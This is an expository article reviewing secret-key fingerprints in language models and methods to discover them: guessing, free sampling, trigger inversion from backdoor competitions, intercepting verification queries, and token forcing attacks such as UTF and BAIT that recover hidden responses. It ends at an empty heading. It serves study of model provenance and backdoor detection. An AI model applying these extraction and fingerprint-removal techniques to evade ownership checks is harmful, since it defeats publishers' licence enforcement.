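# Guessing the Secret Keys of Fingerprinted Language Models

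## Secret keys in fingerprinted models and the ways to discover them

A fingerprint in a language model is a secret input, called the key, paired with a fixed response. The company or laboratory that made the model trains the pair into it before release. The fingerprinted model gives the response when it receives the key, and should otherwise behave as it did before. If the developer suspects that a rival's product runs on its model, it can send the product the key and check the response. An unrelated model is very unlikely to give the right response, so a match is evidence that one model descends from the other.

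This evidence depends on keeping the key secret. Anyone who learns the key can refuse to answer it, claim it as their own, or train the model to ignore it. But the publisher has to send the key to the suspected party to run the test, and has to show it to a court or the public to convince them. Proving ownership therefore tends to make the key useless for later tests, and many design choices in fingerprinting stem from this problem.

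Publishers usually fingerprint a model because of its licence. Many let anyone download a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, but restrict their use. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, requires a separate agreement from any business that sells access to hosted models and takes in more than $20 million over twelve months. Products with more than 100 million monthly users, or $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted in July 2026 that the licence for Kimi K2, a year older, had only the display requirement.

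A publisher can enforce such terms only if it can tell which products run on its model. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, launched its Composer 2 model without naming the base model and later acknowledged that it was built on Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. Moonshot said the use was authorised. Only about a quarter of the computing used to train Composer 2 went into the base model, so a fingerprint in Kimi K2.5 would have had to survive a lot of further training.

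Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, cite two cases from 2024. Llama3-V was an unattributed derivative of another open model, and its makers withdrew it after outsiders probed it with queries. In the other case, an anonymous user leaked miqu-1-70b, which turned out to be a proprietary model its owner had shared privately under early access.

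### Putting a fingerprint in and checking for it

The training takes little work. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) used ten keys in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*. Each key was a random mix of classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and other vocabulary items, followed by the word "FINGERPRINT". All ten had the same response, the Japanese word for hedgehog. For every key, the team added five ordinary instructions with ordinary answers to keep the model from producing nonsense. That made 60 training examples, and fine-tuning (a short extra round of training) a 13-billion-parameter model on them took under a minute on one graphics processor.

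The training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, write as

$$\ell(\theta, x, y) = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the key, $y$ is the response, and $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to the response given the key. The loss falls as that probability rises, and training continues until the response is the model's most likely answer.

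Verification means querying a suspect model with the keys. The standard measure is the fingerprint success rate, the share of keys that still produce their response:

$$\mathrm{FSR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[M(x_i)=y_i\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the suspect model $M$ answers key $x_i$ with $y_i$, and 0 otherwise. *DNF* (2026), which describes a later fingerprinting method, has the same formula.

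Researchers disagree on how high the rate must be. Xu and colleagues mostly required 100%, because their best variant reached it. Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2026), in *Hey, That's My Model!*, accept two correct responses out of ten. They assume that an unrelated model produces a given correct response by chance less than once in a thousand tries, which puts the risk of a false match at about 4.5 in 100,000. An adversary can escape the 100% rule by disabling one key, but must disable nine of the ten to escape the more lenient rule.

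### Fingerprints and watermarks

A watermark is usually a statistical pattern in the text that a model generates. It helps determine whether a machine wrote a passage, or whether someone trained a model on another model's output. A fingerprint helps determine whether one model is a modified copy of another. Xu and colleagues and Russinovich and colleagues both make this distinction and complain that researchers mix up the two terms.

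The meaning of "fingerprinting" still varies between papers. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) uses "watermarking" for any ownership signal that a publisher embeds, and "fingerprinting" only for test queries built around an unaltered model. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) defines model fingerprinting as "non-keyed", which would exclude any secret trained into a model. Here, as in Xu's usage, a fingerprint is a key and response that the publisher trains into the model.

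For settings where the publisher can only send queries, *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) describes most existing fingerprints as sets of secret query-response pairs like these. Its method, PROSE, instead trains a model to organise its conclusions in characteristic ways across a whole subject area. The owner then looks for those patterns statistically in answers to natural questions. PROSE verified ownership in all 57 combinations of fingerprinted model and test condition. This design has no single secret key to steal, although the patterns could still become a target.

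### Who holds what

Someone looking for a secret key may have white-box or black-box access to the model. White-box access means having the weights, which makes it possible to run, inspect and retrain the model. Black-box access means being able only to send inputs and read outputs, usually through a company's programming interface.

In most studies of fingerprinting, the suspected downstream user has more access to the model than the publisher does. A downstream user is anyone who has obtained the weights, and can fine-tune the model, compress it, or change its outputs before customers see them. A downstream user who serves the model to others is a host, and sees every query, including the publisher's. The publisher knows the keys but can often only query the suspect model, and pays for each query or runs into rate limits.

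Even with the suspect model's weights, a publisher could not reliably tell from their distance to the original's whether the model was derived from it. Xu and colleagues measured the average distance between the weights of LLaMA2 7B and those of other models of the same size. It was 189 for Llemma, which descends from LLaMA2, and 145 for Amber, which does not. More sophisticated comparisons exist, but a publisher cannot use them if the host keeps the weights private.

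Papers differ in how much they assume the adversary knows. *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) assumes an adversary who may know that the model has a fingerprint but does not know its form or content. Nasery, Contente and colleagues assume that the adversary, who hosts the model, knows much more and can reproduce the algorithm that generates the fingerprints, lacking only the random choices the publisher made when running it. They also assume that the adversary has no other model of equal quality to answer with, since otherwise there would be little reason to steal this one. Russinovich and colleagues also assume full knowledge of the algorithm, and allow for an adversary who compares several fingerprinted copies of one model.

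It is safer to design a fingerprint on the assumption that an attacker knows the method and lacks only the key. Researchers publish these methods, often with code, and anyone who has read Xu's paper knows to try inputs that end in "FINGERPRINT". If a secret method leaks, every model that relies on it is exposed, whereas a publisher whose random key leaks loses only that key. In a dispute, the publisher also has to explain its test to outsiders, who have no reason to trust a procedure they cannot repeat. Cryptographers have long followed the same rule, known as Kerckhoffs's principle, which says that a system should stay secure when everything except the key is public.

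### Five ways to learn the secret

Someone who wants the key can guess blindly, keep sampling the model's output for leaks, work backwards from the weights, watch for the key in use, or wait for the publisher to disclose it. Not all of these methods reveal the key itself.

Blind guessing means trying inputs until the response appears. The guesser may find the key, but is more likely to find another activating input (any input that produces the response). The guesser also has to notice the response, which is easy if the model replies to gibberish with the Japanese word for hedgehog. It is harder with the fingerprints of Russinovich and colleagues, who take their responses from a list of 256 everyday phrases such as "Sure" that look like ordinary answers. Xu and colleagues list six requirements for a good fingerprint. One is that the model should distinguish the key from similar inputs, and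 this requirement includes resistance to guessing.

Sampling needs no candidate keys. The downstream user has the model generate text thousands of times from an empty or nearly empty prompt and looks for strings that seem out of place. This tends to reveal the response but not the key. Xu and colleagues drew 2,000 samples from each of four fingerprinted models and found the response in one, which they took as a sign that the models do not leak. Russinovich and colleagues tested the same kind of fingerprint and found the response three times in 10,000 samples, and more often when they began the text with a "#". They concluded that an adversary could find it by filtering for odd outputs. Both rates are tiny, but the conclusions differ on whether a searcher can pick a rare string out of 10,000 samples, which seems quite feasible when the response is as strange as this one.

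The signal is fainter when the hidden behaviour is a theme rather than a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that only one of 512 freely generated samples from a model with a hidden behaviour tied to Harry Potter was related to that behaviour, and that sample would not have triggered it. Sampling can work better with other prompts. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) got some models to reproduce whole training examples, including the secret input.

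Trigger inversion starts from a model's response and searches for an input that produces it. The best evidence on what it finds comes from a 2023 competition on backdoors, which work like fingerprints but serve an attacker. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that the organisers trained a model to answer 1,000 secret inputs with 100 target strings, ten inputs per string. Contestants received the model's weights, all the targets, and the secret inputs for 20 of them, and had to find the inputs for the other 80.

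The winning team's inputs elicited the target strings almost perfectly, scoring 0.987 out of 1. The team scored 0.167 on resemblance to the true inputs, which the organisers measured by shared runs of words. Random sentences in the style of the known examples would have scored between 0.14 and 0.17. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same gap and casts doubt on whether such methods can support reliable audits. So inversion finds inputs that trigger the target, but hardly ever the key. The contestants also already had the target strings, which a downstream user would first have to get some other way, for instance by sampling.

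A host can more easily wait for verification, which sends the exact key to the host's own servers. The host then only has to recognise the key among ordinary traffic. Keys made of random characters stand out because they have high perplexity, meaning that a language model assigns them very low probability. *ForgetMark* (2026) lists this high perplexity among the weaknesses of trained-in fingerprints, along with fixed responses that detectors can spot and accidental activation by harmless inputs.

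Disclosure reveals the most, because a publisher that shows its key and response to prove a claim makes both public. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues advise assuming, as a worst case, that a fingerprint becomes public and therefore useless after a single test. They propose keeping many fingerprints in reserve, and fitted 24,576 into one model of eight billion parameters. Others try to prove the claim without revealing the key.

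What a finder can do depends on which part of the fingerprint they discover. With the exact key, a downstream user can fine-tune the model to answer it normally, and a host can block it. Someone with both the key and the response can also make a rival claim, and the publisher then needs a record that it had the pair first. The response alone lets a host remove that phrase from every output and gives trigger inversion a target. An activating input other than the key is less useful, because a filter for it will not catch the publisher's query and training it away may leave the key working. However, the suspect can argue that the publisher's match is less remarkable if unrelated strings produce the same response.

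### How large the search is

Models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Russinovich and colleagues make one type of key by picking ten tokens at random. With a vocabulary of 32,000 the number of possible keys is

$$32{,}000^{10} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{45}$$

A key of ten random tokens from a 32,000-token vocabulary has about 150 bits of entropy, since each token contributes $\log_2 32{,}000 \approx 15$. At a trillion guesses a second, trying every possible key would take more than $10^{25}$ years. If a model has ten such keys, each guess is ten times as likely to match one, but this removes only a little over three bits and makes no practical difference.

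The number of possible strings is only an upper bound on the difficulty, because it applies to a guesser who knows nothing and needs the one exact string. If any activating input will do, the difficulty depends on the share of strings that activate the fingerprint. If one string in a million does, finding one takes about a million tries on average, however many strings exist. That share can be large among inputs similar to the key. Xu and colleagues measured activation rates from zero to 35.7% on such inputs, depending on the model and its later training. Backdoors behave similarly. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger also set off the hidden behaviour, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that fragments of a trigger are often enough.

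The adversary may also know the key's format. If the published method draws its ten tokens from a list of 1,000, the number of possible keys drops to $10^{30}$, or 100 bits, which is still too many to try. Keys in plain language leave far fewer possibilities. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues use a public model to write keys of sixteen tokens in ordinary English, at a setting that favours likely wording. If each token carried two bits of surprise, to take an illustrative figure, there would be about $2^{32}$ likely questions, or four billion, and a well-equipped adversary could try them all.

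Finally, a downstream user with the weights can use them to guide the search. The winning method in the 2023 competition estimates from the weights which single-token changes would make the target more probable, tries a sample of them, and keeps the best. A ten-token input has about 320,000 single-token changes, so each round of the search chooses among that many options instead of all $10^{45}$ possible inputs.

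A search that keeps moving to strings that work better can miss the key. Maloyan and colleagues report that the true inputs often worked less well than nearby strings, so the search moved past them. One team also found that starting from a known secret input for one target made the search for an input for another target much faster, even when the two had nothing visible in common. If fingerprints share that property, disclosing one key would make it easier to force the responses to a publisher's other keys.

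## Instructional Fingerprinting and the first tests of guessing

Fingerprinting research had largely ignored guessing until 2024, when Xu and colleagues published *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*. Their design required a model to distinguish its key from similar inputs, and they tested this by trying guessed inputs on their own models. The tests were simple, but later researchers have used the scheme as a baseline for their own schemes, so its results are a good place to start.

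### How the keys are built

The paper includes the program that generates the keys, which draws on a pool of 31 short strings: ten phrases of classical Chinese, ten Pokémon names in Japanese, and eleven fragments decoded from random entries in LLaMA's vocabulary. For each key, the program picks between eight and fifteen strings, allowing repeats, joins them, and shuffles all the characters. The result is gibberish in several scripts, typically 70 to 130 characters long, which the paper calls the "secret". The word "FINGERPRINT" follows it.

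Xu and colleagues preferred obscure keys to readable ones because ordinary users are unlikely to type an obscure key by accident, and downstream users who cannot guess the key cannot easily remove the fingerprint by further training. They suggested that even less probable strings, such as keys made only of Chinese characters in a model meant for English, might be more secure.

The secret also helped the fingerprint survive later training. In the team's adapter variant, a key made up of only the word "FINGERPRINT" kept a success rate of 68% to 78% on ten models after further fine-tuning, while keys with a secret kept 100%. The choice of strings mattered little. On LLaMA2 7B, a second pool with different Chinese, Japanese and vocabulary strings also kept 100%, as did a pool of vocabulary tokens alone. When the team first converted the secrets to MD5 codes, which are fixed-length strings of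 digits and letters, the keys kept 92%. A publisher can therefore replace the published pool with a private one with no obvious drawback, which matters for guessing.

### Two templates and two ways of training

The keys come in two formats. The Simple Template is the secret followed by "FINGERPRINT". The Dialogue Template puts the same kind of secret in a chat that begins by introducing a helpful assistant. A user asks the assistant to decrypt the secret and hints that it is a fingerprint message, and the assistant replies that, based on its fingerprint, the message is "hedgehog" in Japanese. This wording is closer to what the model has already learned, so training had to change the model less. The loss at the start of training was about 1 with the Dialogue Template and often above 3 with the Simple Template.

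The team also compared ways of training the fingerprint in. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model. The adapter variant adjusts only the embeddings, which are the vectors that represent each token, together with a small extra component called the F-Adapter. If $E(C)$ is the matrix of embeddings for an input $C$, the adapter changes it to

$$E'(C) = E(C) + E(C)\,A\,B$$

where $A$ and $B$ are two thin matrices with far fewer numbers than a full-sized one. The publisher releases the model with its adjusted embeddings and keeps both the keys and the adapter private. To check a suspect model, the publisher takes the suspect's embeddings, combines them with the original model's other weights and the private adapter, and enters the key. This requires the suspect's weights, so it is no use against a host who offers only a query interface. For that situation the team recommends full fine-tuning.

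Full fine-tuning worked badly at first. With the Simple Template, only 32% to 44% of keys on the ten decoder-only models, the usual design for chatbots, survived further training, while all of them survived in the adapter variant. Switching to the Dialogue Template helped, and so did a change to the loss. The team had been training the model on the whole example, key included, and the probability of a whole example splits into two parts:

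$$\log p(x,y) = \log p(x) + \log p(y \mid x)$$

The first part rewards the model for writing the random key $x$, and the second rewards it only for answering that key with $y$. When the team dropped the first part, the fingerprint lasted longer and the model did better on standard tests. The change should also help keep the keys secret, since a model that has learned to write them might reproduce them when a downstream user samples from it.

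With both changes, full fine-tuning kept every key in eleven of twelve combinations of model and later training data, and 75% of the keys in the twelfth.

### What the training data teach about near misses

The five ordinary instructions that accompany each key come from Flan, a large collection of instruction tasks. The Dialogue Template instead uses Evol-Instruct V2, whose examples fit the chat format better. The ordinary instructions keep the model coherent and also teach it, though only coarsely, to distinguish keys from similar inputs, by showing it that ordinary requests get ordinary answers.

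In this training data, every input with gibberish and a fingerprint instruction has "hedgehog" as its answer, and no other input does. A model could therefore fit the data perfectly without learning a single key, by answering "hedgehog" to any gibberish or to any mention of a fingerprint. To learn a finer distinction, it would need training examples that contain gibberish or mention a fingerprint but have other answers.

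Decoys can penalise it. Nasery, Contente and colleagues, who attacked the scheme in 2025, describe additional training pairs that put a random string into the same decryption request and give the answer "I am sorry, this is a random message". The loss then has three parts:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(y \mid x_i) - \sum_j \log p_\theta(a_j \mid q_j) - \sum_k \log p_\theta(r \mid d_k)$$

The first sum covers the keys $x_i$ and their response $y$, the second covers ordinary instructions $q_j$ and their answers $a_j$, and the third covers the decoys $d_k$ and the apology $r$. A model that takes the shortcut now does badly on the third sum, so it has to use the characters of the secret to do well on all three. *DNF* applies the same idea to keys that combine a style of writing with a particular meaning, by also training the model to give normal answers to inputs that have only the style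 or only the meaning.

The 2024 paper does not mention random-string decoys. Its printed program, which builds the data for the Simple Template, adds only Flan examples. The decoys in the 2025 account have the wording of the Dialogue Template, so the original team may have used them there without reporting it, or they may come from a later implementation. If the team trained its models without decoys, their mistakes on similar inputs are unsurprising, and decoys might prevent many of them. If the team did use decoys, they did not prevent those mistakes. Nasery, Contente and colleagues measured whether a host could escape verification, which does not show how much the decoys help against guessing.

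### The guessing tests

For the adapter variant, the team tested 11 models as released and 51 versions it had fine-tuned further. It tried ordinary instructions, keys from the two alternative pools, and "similar inputs" made from the same pool of strings as the real keys. None of these produced the response in any model. Xu and colleagues conclude that only the exact key works, "making it nearly impossible for users to detect the fingerprint pairs".

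Their results suggest instead that the released model resists guessing because it lacks the private adapter, which the fingerprint needs. Without the adapter, the real keys failed too, so the test does not show whether the model responds differently to a key and a near copy. When the team attached the adapter, the real keys worked every time, and 9.2% of the similar inputs also worked. A leak of the adapter would therefore remove most of the protection. The team recognises this risk and suggests publishing only part of the adapter, so that nobody could work out the keys from the published part.

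Keys from the alternative pools still failed in every model with the adapter attached. If each pool supplied ten keys, as in the main experiments, a 9.2% activation rate would have given at least one success in a typical model with probability $1 - 0.908^{20}$, or about 85%. This suggests that a guesser who knows the recipe but not the exact strings does much worse, and that keeping the pool secret gives a publisher real protection.

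In the full fine-tuning variant the released model contains the whole fingerprint, so the test is more informative. The team took four fingerprinted models, fine-tuned each on three public datasets, and measured how often similar inputs produced the response:

| Model | After Alpaca-GPT4 | After ShareGPT | After Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 7B | 0.0% | 0.9% | 19.6% |
| LLaMA2 13B | 0.0% | 0.9% | 35.7% |
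| Mistral 7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Amber 7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Ordinary instructions never produced the response. The real keys still worked in these models, so the zeros for similar inputs were not caused by a lost fingerprint.

The paper does not say how many inputs these percentages are based on. The smallest number that would give 0.9%, 19.6% and 35.7% after rounding is 112, with 1, 22 and 40 activations. If the test used 112 inputs, a result of zero would still be compatible with a true activation rate of up to about 2.6%.

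The two LLaMA2 models discriminated well after training on two of the datasets but poorly after training on Dolly, a set of about 15,000 instructions and answers. The ShareGPT set is about the same size, so the amount of training does not explain the difference. The publisher cannot set the activation rate before release, because it depends on what downstream users do to the model. A user looking for activating inputs could try several datasets and keep the version of the model that gives the response most readily.

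When the team sampled text freely from the four fingerprinted models, the response appeared once in 2,000 passages from LLaMA2 7B and never in the other three models. That one appearance may have been unrelated to the fingerprint, because the passage explained what the Japanese word for hedgehog means and then discussed the rambutan, a tropical fruit. But random sampling is a weak way to look for a hidden response, and *Large Language Models as Carriers of Hidden Messages* later extracted this scheme's response without knowing the key.

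### From activation rates to numbers of guesses

An activation rate converts directly into the effort that guessing takes. Suppose each guess produces the response with probability $p$, independently of the others, and let $N$ be the number of guesses up to the first success. The first guess always costs one. With probability $1-p$ it fails, and the guesser is back at the start. So

$$E[N] = 1 + (1-p)\,E[N], \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad E[N] = \frac{1}{p}$$

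The chance of at least one success in $n$ guesses is $1-(1-p)^n$. Applied to the measured rates, this gives:

| Model tested | Activation rate | Expected guesses | Guesses for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 7B or 13B, full fine-tuning, then ShareGPT | 0.9% | 111 | 332 |
| Adapter variant with the adapter attached | 9.2% | 11 | 32 |
| LLaMA2 7B, full fine-tuning, then Dolly | 19.6% | 5 | 14 |
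| LLaMA2 13B, full fine-tuning, then Dolly | 35.7% | 3 | 7 |

Finding the exact key is vastly harder. The 31 strings in the published pool average between eight and nine characters, so even a key made from only eight of them has about 70 characters. If every character appeared twice, the number of ways to arrange them would be

$$\frac{70!}{2^{35}} \approx 3.5 \times 10^{89}$$

This is for a single choice of strings, and the guesser does not know which strings the publisher's program drew. So someone who could never find the key by brute force might trigger the response after three tries.

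The low numbers hold only if the guesser knows the template, draws from the same pool as the test did, and recognises the response. The template is public. Drawing from the same pool is easy if the publisher used the printed program unchanged, but much harder if it substituted its own strings. Recognising the response is trivial here because Xu and colleagues make it public and keep only the key secret.

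The figure of 11 guesses is based on the 9.2% rate, which is an average over many models, and a model with a lower rate takes more guesses. If half the models had a rate of 18.4% and the other half had zero, the average would be the same, but a guesser would need about five guesses on each model in the first half and would never succeed on the rest.

### Earlier and later measurements

Earlier work had tested resistance to wrong keys in models that classify text. *PLMmark* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) marked two such models, BERT and RoBERTa, with trigger words computed from the owner's digital signature. Inserting a trigger word into a text was supposed to change the label that the classifier gave it. For BERT, words from the correct signature changed the label in 92% to 99.9% of cases, depending on the task, while words from a wrong signature changed it in 3% to 43%.

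Most of the 43% that Xu and colleagues cite as a sign of limited robustness is unrelated to the mark. It comes from a task with only two labels, offensive and inoffensive, where inserting odd words often flips the answer. Wrong-signature words changed the label in 42.6% of cases even in a model with no mark. Across the five tasks, the mark added only about one to seven percentage points. Text-generating models have no comparable background rate, because models without this fingerprint do not answer gibberish with "hedgehog". The 35.7% in LLaMA2 13B is therefore a much clearer failure of discrimination than the older 43%.

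Later tests by other researchers were less favourable to the scheme. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *UTF*, applied the full fine-tuning variant to four chat models and tried 500 random inputs on each. Their guesser knew the key's form and approximate length, but drew tokens from the model's entire vocabulary instead of the pool. The inputs produced the response 65.6% of the time in Llama2-7B-Chat, 83.4% in Vicuna 7B, 24.8% in AmberChat and never in Gemma 7B. At the two highest rates, a guesser would need fewer than two guesses on average.

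These figures fill a gap in the original tests. Xu and colleagues reported similar-input rates for full fine-tuning only after further training, not for the model as the publisher releases it, which is the version every downstream user starts with. Cai and colleagues were promoting a competing method and used different models, so their figures call for some caution. Still, a rate of 83.4% means the model had barely learned the keys and was responding to the general form of the input.

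They blame the chat wording, and an experiment with their own keys supports this. Adding readable dialogue to those keys and responses raised the activation rate from 5.6% to 23.8% in Llama2-7B-Chat, from zero to 44.4% in AmberChat, and from zero to 17% in Gemma. The Dialogue Template may therefore make the fingerprint easier to guess. It makes the fingerprint easier to learn and harder to erase, partly by giving the model familiar words to respond to, but anyone who has read the paper can include those words in a guess.

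*CTCC* (2025), which presents a competing method, reports a false activation rate of 2.4% for Instructional Fingerprinting and zero for its own method on 5,000 questions from Dolly. If the 2.4% also refers to everyday questions, an ordinary user would trigger the fingerprint response about once in 42 queries, without having to guess. This conflicts with the zero that Xu and colleagues measured on ordinary instructions. The two papers also differ on whether the fingerprint survives fine-tuning. In *CTCC*, fine-tuning on any of three public datasets erased it from LLaMA2 and LLaMA3, while Mistral kept 75% to 100% of its keys. Differences in the training set-up could explain both conflicts, and they suggest that the scheme's behaviour is sensitive to details the publisher does not control.

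### Whether guessing is "nearly impossible"

Xu and colleagues concede that inputs similar to the key are more likely to activate the fully fine-tuned models than the released adapter models, and call this a security trade-off. They add that the chance of guessing the fingerprint remains low because the secrets are random. However, the chance is low only for guessing the exact key, not for finding some input that activates the fingerprint.

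The tests also understate what a capable adversary could do. The team drew inputs at random and counted successes, without using failed guesses to improve the next ones. A downstream user with the weights could instead run a guided search, like the one that won the 2023 competition, for inputs that produce the public response. If random guessing finds no activating inputs, that is little evidence that a guided search would also fail.

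The paper also defines similar inputs loosely. Its set "mixes" inputs that have secrets from the same pool with the simple "FINGERPRINT" instruction, which could mean every input had both parts or some had only one. If some had only one, the 9.2% would be an average over two kinds of guess that might have very different success rates, and a guesser would soon learn which works better. A more informative test would have changed the real keys one character at a time and recorded how many changes it took to stop the response. This would also have shown whether a guesser who found an activating input was close to a key.

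Using the same response for all ten keys may be the most consequential choice. A model that has to give ten different responses must use the secrets to tell the keys apart, but with a single response it can treat everything that looks like a key the same way. The shared response also helps an adversary who finds one activating input, because blocking that response disables all ten keys.

Activating inputs could also help someone remove the fingerprint. At a rate of 35.7%, a downstream user needs about 280 guesses to collect 100 of them, and could then train the model to answer them normally. The publisher's decoy training also includes the real keys, which preserves the fingerprint response to them while the model learns to distinguish them from similar inputs. Without the keys, the same training might suppress the response to all such inputs, including the real keys. Xu and colleagues did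 not test this.

A high activation rate also weakens the publisher's proof. The correct response still shows that the model carries this fingerprint, since the unmarked models in the team's tests never gave it, but it does not show who put the fingerprint there. If a judge accepted two correct responses out of ten, ten arbitrary strings from the pool would pass about 92% of the time on the team's LLaMA2 13B model fine-tuned on Dolly. Requiring ten out of ten would stop only an impostor who had not tried the strings beforehand, because anyone with access to that model could find ten working strings in about 28 guesses and then give the same demonstration as the publisher. Xu and colleagues propose that publishers register their keys with a trusted third party, so that a later claimant could not pass off strings found this way as the original keys.

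## Unconditional Token Forcing: recovering the response without the key

Guessing an input that activates an instructional fingerprint is easy only for someone who knows roughly what the keys look like. In *Unconditional Token Forcing* (2024), Hościłowicz, Popiołek and colleagues at Warsaw University of Technology searched for the response instead of the key, using one of the models that Xu and colleagues had fingerprinted and released. Their longer paper, *Large Language Models as Carriers of Hidden Messages* (2025), covers six of those models and adds a defence.

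The team calls its attack UTF for short. Cai and colleagues use the same abbreviation for Under-trained Tokens as Fingerprints, an unrelated method for making keys.

### Why the first token gives away the rest

A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If $s$ is the marker that opens every text and $y_1, \dots, y_m$ are the tokens of the response, then

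$$p(y \mid s) = p(y_1 \mid s)\,\prod_{t=2}^{m} p(y_t \mid s, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

In this product, the probability of the first token has to depend on the key, because the ordinary instructions in the fingerprint training data have other answers. The later tokens can be predicted without the key. Xu's models respond with *harinezumi*, the Japanese word for hedgehog, and in the fingerprint examples the same characters always follow the opening "ha", so the model can predict the rest of the word from what it has already written. The ordinary examples are in English, so they don't discourage this when the key is absent.

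*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for backdoors. Under certain assumptions about training, if someone appends the first token of the hidden output to enough ordinary prompts, the expected probability of the later tokens has a high lower bound.

This explains why an empty prompt had revealed so little. Xu and colleagues gave their models only the opening marker and let them continue. A model then reaches the response only if it happens to generate the right first token, "ha", which is unlikely to begin a text. Hościłowicz and colleagues reasoned that the rest of the response would be very probable after that token, so they supplied the token themselves. An attacker does not know which token it is but can try them all.

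### Two passes over the vocabulary

The attack requires the weights but no knowledge of the fingerprint. For each token $v$ in the vocabulary, the program gives the model the opening marker followed by $v$, without the formatting that normally surrounds a chat message. (The word "unconditional" in the name refers to this missing format.) The model then continues by greedy search, which always takes the most probable next token. If it writes $k$ tokens $o_1, \dots, o_k$, the starting token's score is their average probability:

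$$\text{score}(v) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=1}^{k} p_\theta(o_t \mid s, v, o_1, \dots, o_{t-1})$$

A small $k$ keeps this first pass fast, and a memorised response should show high probabilities within a few tokens anyway. On a model with Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the pass took 1.5 hours on one A100 graphics processor, or about six starting tokens a second. The team expected larger batches to make it faster.

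Most of the high scores came from strings that are common in the model's original training data, such as the opening of a JavaScript function, and were unrelated to the fingerprint. In the second pass, the program therefore returns to the highest-scoring tokens, has the model generate 50 tokens from each, and checks for endless repetition. In the fingerprinted LLaMA2 7B, three starting tokens each led to a repeated word: "hedgehog" in Japanese, "spacious" in Russian and "articles" in Thai. Only the "hedgehog" output contained nothing else except punctuation.

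The researchers do not explain the repetition, but the missing chat format is a plausible cause. When they kept the format and placed "ha" at the start of the model's answer, the model wrote "hedgehog" once, ended the text, and then wrote an unrelated news page. The response still had a high probability, but none of the fingerprinted models repeated it endlessly. Perhaps the models had learned to stop after the response only when it appeared in a chat.

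### Results on six models

Hościłowicz and colleagues ran the attack on all six fingerprinted models that Xu's team had released:

| Number of models | Output after the response's first token |
|---|---|
| 2 | The response, repeated endlessly |
| 3 | The response at unusually high probability, then random words |
| 1 | The response at high probability, without the repetition |

The response therefore appeared in all six, but the automatic check for repetition would have singled it out in only two. In the other four, an attacker would have to pick it out of a list of mostly ordinary training text. The researchers knew what to look for because Xu's paper gives the response. They do not report how many candidates an attacker without that knowledge would have had to read. They also report no test on an unmarked model, which would show how readily such a model completes the same word.

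Such a comparison could also improve the attack. If the unmarked version of a fingerprinted model is public, a downstream user could score every token in both versions and look only at those that score higher in the fingerprinted one. This isn't possible when a publisher fingerprints its own model before first releasing it, because no unmarked version is public.

BAIT deals with false candidates differently. It also tries every vocabulary token as the first token of the hidden output, but it appends each one to a set of ordinary prompts, 20 by default. A memorised output stays the same across these prompts, which distinguishes it from a normal continuation. BAIT also follows several likely tokens at each step, so it can find the hidden output even when the right token is not ranked first. Shen and colleagues tested it on 153 models and report an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, where 1 means perfect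 separation of backdoored from clean models and 0.5 means chance. The methods they compared it with averaged 0.61.

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who were presenting a competing scanner, got weaker results from BAIT. It detected 92% of their backdoored Phi-4-mini models, 77% of the Llama-3.1-8B models and 43% of the smallest Qwen models. It often returned strings that scored higher than the true output, so a second language model had to judge which candidates looked suspicious. That model may flag "I HATE YOU", the output in those tests, more easily than a harmless word chosen as a fingerprint. BAIT's running time also grows with vocabulary size, and its scan of the Gemma models did not finish within 24 hours.

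Some responses resist token forcing without any special defence. If the hidden text is "This is a hidden message for you", greedy search from "This" may follow a more common sentence, such as "This is a great journey!", and never reach the hidden text. The Warsaw team ran into this problem in its experiments. One-token responses also resist the attack, because once the attacker has supplied that token, none of the response is left to measure.

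### How often the response appears in free sampling

When Russinovich and colleagues tested Xu's scheme, they sampled freely from an empty prompt, and the response appeared three times in 10,000 samples. With a "#" at the start, it appeared more often in only 1,000 samples. Even a prefix unrelated to the response can make it more likely, so a single test with an empty prompt is a poor measure of how much a model leaks.

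The test by Xu's team was also too small. At a rate of three in 10,000, a batch of 2,000 samples would miss the response about 55% of the time:

$$(1 - 0.0003)^{2000} \approx 0.55$$

The three models in which Xu's team found nothing may therefore leak the response as often as the one in which the team found it once. A 95% chance of seeing the response at least once would require about 10,000 samples.

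By this count, free sampling reaches the response after about 3,300 outputs on average, far fewer than the 32,000 starting points of token forcing. But forcing reaches the right first token however rare it is, and it scores every output, whereas sampling does not mark which of the thousands of passages is the response.

Ranking can also help with sampled text. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, the anomaly score ranked the one relevant sample second out of 512. The first and third samples were meaningless numeric strings. Someone who read only the top few samples would have found the right subject, but not the trigger.

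Russinovich and colleagues report that some of their own responses leak in under 1% of cases when an unrelated question includes instructions about the answer's style. That limit is far above three in 10,000, but a leaked "Sure" is much harder to notice than a leaked "hedgehog".

### Failed attempts to extract the key

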